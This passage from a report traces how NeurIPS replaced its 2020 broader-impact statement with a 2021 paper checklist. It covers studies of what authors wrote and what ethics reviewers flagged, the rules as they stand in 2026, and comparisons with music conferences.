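The interviews by Do and colleagues suggest that seeing unintended consequences changes research more than paperwork does. Of their 20 participants, 18 had seen their work have such consequences, and 13 of these described how this had affected later decisions. Three had abandoned a project or an idea, and one changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work. All considered it important to look for unintended consequences in advance, but none did so routinely.

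Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, provide the most direct evidence on whether ethics requirements change research, although they studied reviewers' objections rather than authors' statements. They followed papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from another machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, after reviewers had flagged ethical concerns. They found 446 later versions and compared each with the original. In 217, the authors had made no visible change in response to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76, or 17%, contained relevant changes to methods or procedures, such as removing information that identified people.

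Even the 17% may overstate the effect of the flags, because some authors might have made the same changes anyway. But Nishi and colleagues also could not count projects that authors dropped because of a flag. They read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

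## How a checklist replaced the statement, and how authors have used it

NeurIPS required the broader-impact statement for one year. For the 2021 conference, four new program chairs dropped it and asked every author to complete a paper checklist instead. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they wanted to build on the statement and on a reproducibility checklist NeurIPS had introduced in 2019. The new checklist also covered limitations, research ethics and negative effects on society.

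### The 2021 rule

Ashurst and colleagues quote the checklist's question about society: "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors had to answer yes, no or not applicable, and could add a short justification and a pointer to the relevant part of the paper. The chairs preferred a "yes", but they expected some authors to answer "no" and promised not to reject papers for it, so the discussion itself was optional.

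The question covered only harms, whereas the 2020 rule had also covered benefits. Authors therefore could not justify a "yes" by describing only the benefits of their method.

Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but unlike the 2020 statements, it counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The average 2020 statement, at 169 words, would have filled perhaps a third of the extra page. But the chairs only encouraged authors to use the page for societal impact. Authors could instead use the space for another experiment or a clearer proof, either of which would probably do more to get the paper accepted than a paragraph on misuse.

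The chairs had concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They also hoped authors would think about these matters earlier, so they put the questions in the paper template, where authors would see them while writing. That is better than seeing them on deadline day, but most researchers have already chosen their methods and data by the time they open the template.

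### Which of the survey's proposals NeurIPS adopted

Abuhamad and Rheault had asked the 2021 chairs for examples, guidelines, rewards for good statements, workshops, and a way to share the assessment with people other than the authors. The chairs went furthest on guidelines, naming harms that authors might consider, such as disinformation, surveillance, unfairness and the environmental cost of training huge models. A separate committee, which included two legal scholars, wrote the conference's first public ethics guidelines. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, explain that the committee started from guidance that only the ethics reviewers had received in 2020. Authors could now read the criteria that ethics reviewers would apply to their papers.

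Survey respondents had requested examples most often, but the chairs did less to meet this request. A list of possible harms helps an author decide what to write about, but the announcement included no model discussions to show what a good one looks like.

The chairs also wanted to place "minimal burden on authors", which would have pleased the respondents who resented the statement. Under the new rule, authors no longer had to write an essay. It was less clear that the change reduced the work for theorists, because they had been able to opt out in one sentence in 2020 and now had to answer a list of questions, even if many of the answers were "n/a".

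The chairs promised to instruct reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and harms, and not to punish them for it. This was sensible, since a candid author might alert reviewers to a problem. But authors cannot tell whether a reviewer has followed such an instruction, whereas a prize for the best discussion, which the chairs did not offer, would have been public.

Shared assessment made the least progress. Dozens of researchers and ethics experts helped design the checklist, but each paper's authors still completed it alone. Specialists from other disciplines saw a paper only if a reviewer or area chair flagged it for ethics review.

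### Whether the survey influenced the chairs

Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that they had read "the author feedback from the NeurIPS 2020 survey" and listened to the broader-impacts workshop. The chairs may have meant Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, because the two had called their questionnaire "NeurIPS 2020 Feedback on the Broader Impact Statement" and presented the results at that workshop.

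The chairs more likely meant a questionnaire that the conference itself had sent to authors. "The NeurIPS 2020 survey" would be an odd name for an open online form created by two employees of a company, and 13 of the form's 50 respondents had not submitted a paper. Ashurst and colleagues also seem to have read the phrase this way, since they call the chairs' source "an author survey" and cite Abuhamad and Rheault elsewhere in the same paper without connecting the two. The chairs did not name the survey's authors or link to it, so it is uncertain which survey they meant.

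The workshop is a more plausible route. Deborah Raji, who helped organise it, became one of the two ethics review chairs in 2021 and joined the committee that wrote the guidelines. Iason Gabriel, another member of that committee, spoke on a panel at the workshop, according to Partnership on AI's account of the day. Either could have come across the survey there, but it was only one of the 15 papers. When the committee credited those who had asked for more structure, it named Nanayakkara and colleagues, Prunkl and colleagues, and Partnership on AI, but not Abuhamad and Rheault.

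The similarity between the survey's proposals and the new rule is weak evidence that the survey influenced the chairs, who could have heard the same request for guidance from many other people. The chairs also borrowed ideas, and sometimes exact wording, from other checklists and conferences. The survey may have added to the impression that authors were dissatisfied, but nothing on record shows that it changed the rule.

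### What authors wrote in 2021

Abuhamad then joined Liu and six other researchers to study how authors responded to the new rule. Because authors could discuss social impact anywhere in a paper, the team could not just collect one section from each. They wrote a program that searched the accepted papers and their appendices for five phrases, including "broader impact", "societal impact" and "negative impact". When it found one, it extracted the text from there to the next section heading. It found such passages in 768 of 2,334 papers, or 32.9%.

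A search of this kind can miss a discussion that uses other words. To check, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers in which the program had found nothing, and none discussed social impact. But a dozen is a small sample. If one in five of the 1,566 had contained an overlooked discussion, a random dozen would still have included none of them about 7% of the time, and the true share of papers with a discussion would have been about 46%. The search could also have counted papers with no discussion, because the checklist question itself contains the words "societal impacts" and some authors published their completed checklists. Liu and colleagues compared the extracted text with the original for 72 papers, which should have revealed this problem if it was common.

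In 2020, by contrast, 90% of accepted papers included at least an attempt at a statement. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that interest in social impact fell by almost two-thirds in a year. In 2020, NeurIPS required a section and let only some authors decline, and the 90% includes papers whose statements mentioned only benefits. The 32.9% is the share that wrote something when the question concerned harm and authors could simply answer "no" on a form. An author who thought carefully about misuse, found nothing worth reporting and answered "n/a" would have complied fully with the 2021 rule but would not be included in that share.

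The difference does show how much of the 2020 text depended on the requirement. Even if the true figure for 2021 was 46%, about half of the authors wrote nothing once they had the choice. The median discussion in the main body of a paper was 113 words, slightly shorter than the median statement of 2020, even though writing one was now voluntary. The page limit may have been partly responsible, since about a fifth of the 768 papers had a discussion only in the appendix, where the limit did not apply.

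Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of these passages to see whether authors seemed to believe they could do anything about the harms they described, and whether they accepted responsibility for doing it.

| Content of the passage | Passages (of 231) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed positive impacts | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about uses outside the intended setting | 41 | 18% |
| Described malicious users | 33 | 14% |
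| Proposed a way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
| Said theoretical work has no social impact | 18 | 8% |
| Carried out a way to reduce harm | 5 | 2% |

The numbers for reducing harm are low even though the conference's guidelines asked authors to discuss this. Some of the 26 proposals were also very general. One group, whose algorithm could help someone identify members of minorities and discriminate against them, wrote that people should ensure it was not used for anything with negative social impacts. One of the five papers that took action was about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. It raised concerns about the energy needed to train these models and offered a faster approximation algorithm. This was useful, but a faster algorithm is also an ordinary technical achievement, and the researchers might have pursued it without any concern for the environment.

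Authors passed responsibility to others in three main ways. Some left it to practitioners, the people who would apply the method, and told them to take "care" without explaining what that involved. Others blamed their whole subfield. One team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, noted that all clustering methods can raise fairness and privacy problems and that theirs added no new ones. A third group left the problem to future research.

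Liu and colleagues worry that researchers who repeatedly write that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. This is plausible, but they could not test it because they did not interview authors or follow them over time. Some authors may have been right. Someone who improves a general clustering method cannot know who will use it, and admitting that is better than inventing a plan. Liu and colleagues accept that some effects are impossible to foresee. Their complaint is stronger against authors who identified a specific danger, such as the development of biochemical weapons, and did not explain why the work was worth the risk.

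### Ethics reviews in 2021

The 2021 organisers expanded the ethics review from 13 papers to hundreds. Bengio and colleagues report in their retrospective that they recruited 105 ethics reviewers and that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). They described the process as "educational, not prohibitive". NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical problems, and all eight met the condition. It rejected one paper, compared with four in 2020. The rejected paper's authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

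Ordinary reviewers were poor at deciding which papers to flag for ethics review. In an experiment on reviewing consistency, two independent committees each assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced less overlap, with under one shared paper on average, but whether a paper received an ethics review still depended heavily on who read it. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others missed papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the chairs found these papers only through a keyword search late in the process.

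The ethics reviewers also disagreed with one another. The published percentages imply that when two of them read the same paper, both saw an ethical issue in only about 39% of cases, neither saw one in about 35%, and they were split in the other 26%.

The chairs had hoped the checklist would direct ethics reviewers to the relevant passages, but the authors' pointers were not enough. Reviewers often had to read the whole paper to judge whether its authors had thought about the ethics. Bengio and colleagues noted that separate sections on limitations and negative impact would make this easier, although reviewers might still need to read everything. The difficulty resulted from the flexibility the chairs had given authors a few months earlier.

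Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. These were all the accepted papers that had received an ethics review, plus a few rejected papers whose authors agreed to publication. The reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the public reviews better represent problems that authors could fix than problems they could not.

About 70% of the ethics reviews raised questions that needed judgement, such as whether a method would reinforce racial bias or help with surveillance. About 22% concerned rules and paperwork, usually missing information about the approval of research on people or animals. Reviewers asked for additions to the paper in 64 reviews and for removals in only six, one of which concerned experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Like the authors, the reviewers focused more on describing problems than on reducing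 harm. They recommended identifying or discussing a problem in half of the reviews, and reducing the harm in about a quarter.

Reviewers sometimes reasoned like the authors, too. One defended a paper that used two questionable image datasets, arguing that the datasets were well established and that no single group of authors should have to answer for them. Another rejected this kind of argument. When authors replied that every other model also needed vast amounts of data, the reviewer said this did not address the concern.

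Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews, and in every reply they were open to at least some of the suggestions. One group agreed to replace a withdrawn dataset, which it had chosen only because an earlier paper had used it. This willingness is weak evidence that authors made the changes, because they wanted NeurIPS to accept their papers and the organisers checked for changes only when acceptance was conditional. Bengio and colleagues found that authors had replied to 31% of all ethics reviews, including the private ones.

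### The rule in 2026

The main terms have hardly changed since. In its *FAQ for Authors*, NeurIPS (2025) told authors they did not need a broader-impacts section but should still consider negative impacts, and referred them to the 2021 announcement for the reasons behind the checklist. The *Main Track Handbook* from NeurIPS (2026) repeats this advice almost word for word. The checklist question now covers positive as well as negative impacts.

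| Term | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate section | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Page limit for submissions | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Discussion counts towards limit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Checklist in the published paper | No such checklist | Encouraged | Required |

The rule on length is still confusing. The discussion "may not exceed the page limit", but authors may put it in the supplementary material "if appropriate", and supplementary material does not count towards that limit.

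NeurIPS still tells reviewers to reward candour, and a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. But ethics now counts towards the overall score, which it did not in 2020. To receive either of the two highest scores in 2026, a paper must have no unaddressed ethical considerations. Reviewers can give either of the two lowest scores to a paper that addresses such considerations badly or not at all. However, reviewers who request an ethics review should not lower the score in advance.

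Some papers now risk a request for revision or rejection if they leave out the discussion. NeurIPS gives reviewers two examples of a clear ethics concern that needs no specialist opinion: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and a paper that does not discuss the "dual-use implications" of a method that people could use for harm as well as good. The discussion is therefore optional for a theorem about convergence rates, but much less so for a system that clones voices. This is closer to what some of the survey's respondents wanted, a clear indication of when a statement was necessary, though an author would have to read the notes on the review form to find it.

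The ethics review also continues. Reviewers and area chairs can flag possible violations of the conference's code of ethics, which bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers advise but cannot reject a paper, though the program chairs can in extreme cases.

### The complaint about bureaucracy

In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) call the checklist "long and tedious" and urge NeurIPS to reconsider it. They argue that it does not reach the people who read the papers, and that checklists teach researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy.

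The chairs had introduced the checklist partly to avoid this. They wanted to reduce the burden and make responsible practice a normal part of writing a paper. Barnett and colleagues did not study completed NeurIPS checklists or interview the people who filled them in, so their criticism is an informed opinion. Their point about readers was stronger in 2021, when authors could leave the checklist out of the published version. Authors must now include it, but it comes after the references and any appendices, where few people are likely to look. Free-form statements don't prevent resentment either, as the survey's respondents had made clear.

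Barnett and colleagues studied ethics statements in their own field, which allows a comparison between voluntary and compulsory rules. In 2024 the main conference on music information retrieval, ISMIR, offered authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it, close to the 32.9% at NeurIPS in 2021. The statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020. Eight of the 37 did not discuss ethical consequences, and six of those only reported that a review board had approved the project.

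NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires a statement. Barnett and colleagues found one in 49 of the 50 NIME papers on AI from 2024 and 2025. Most followed the wording of the instructions closely and covered little beyond funding and the recruitment of participants. The requirement evidently produced more statements but seldom more reflection. The authors were not entirely to blame, because NIME's instructions list funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and contain no explicit prompt about effects on society.

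Other conferences have kept some form of separate statement. Barnett and colleagues cite the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency as allowing or requiring an extra page for one. They want music conferences to require such a page too, and to collect it a week before the paper deadline so that authors do not leave it until last. They also want the call for papers to link to excellent statements from earlier years, the kind of help the survey's respondents most wanted.
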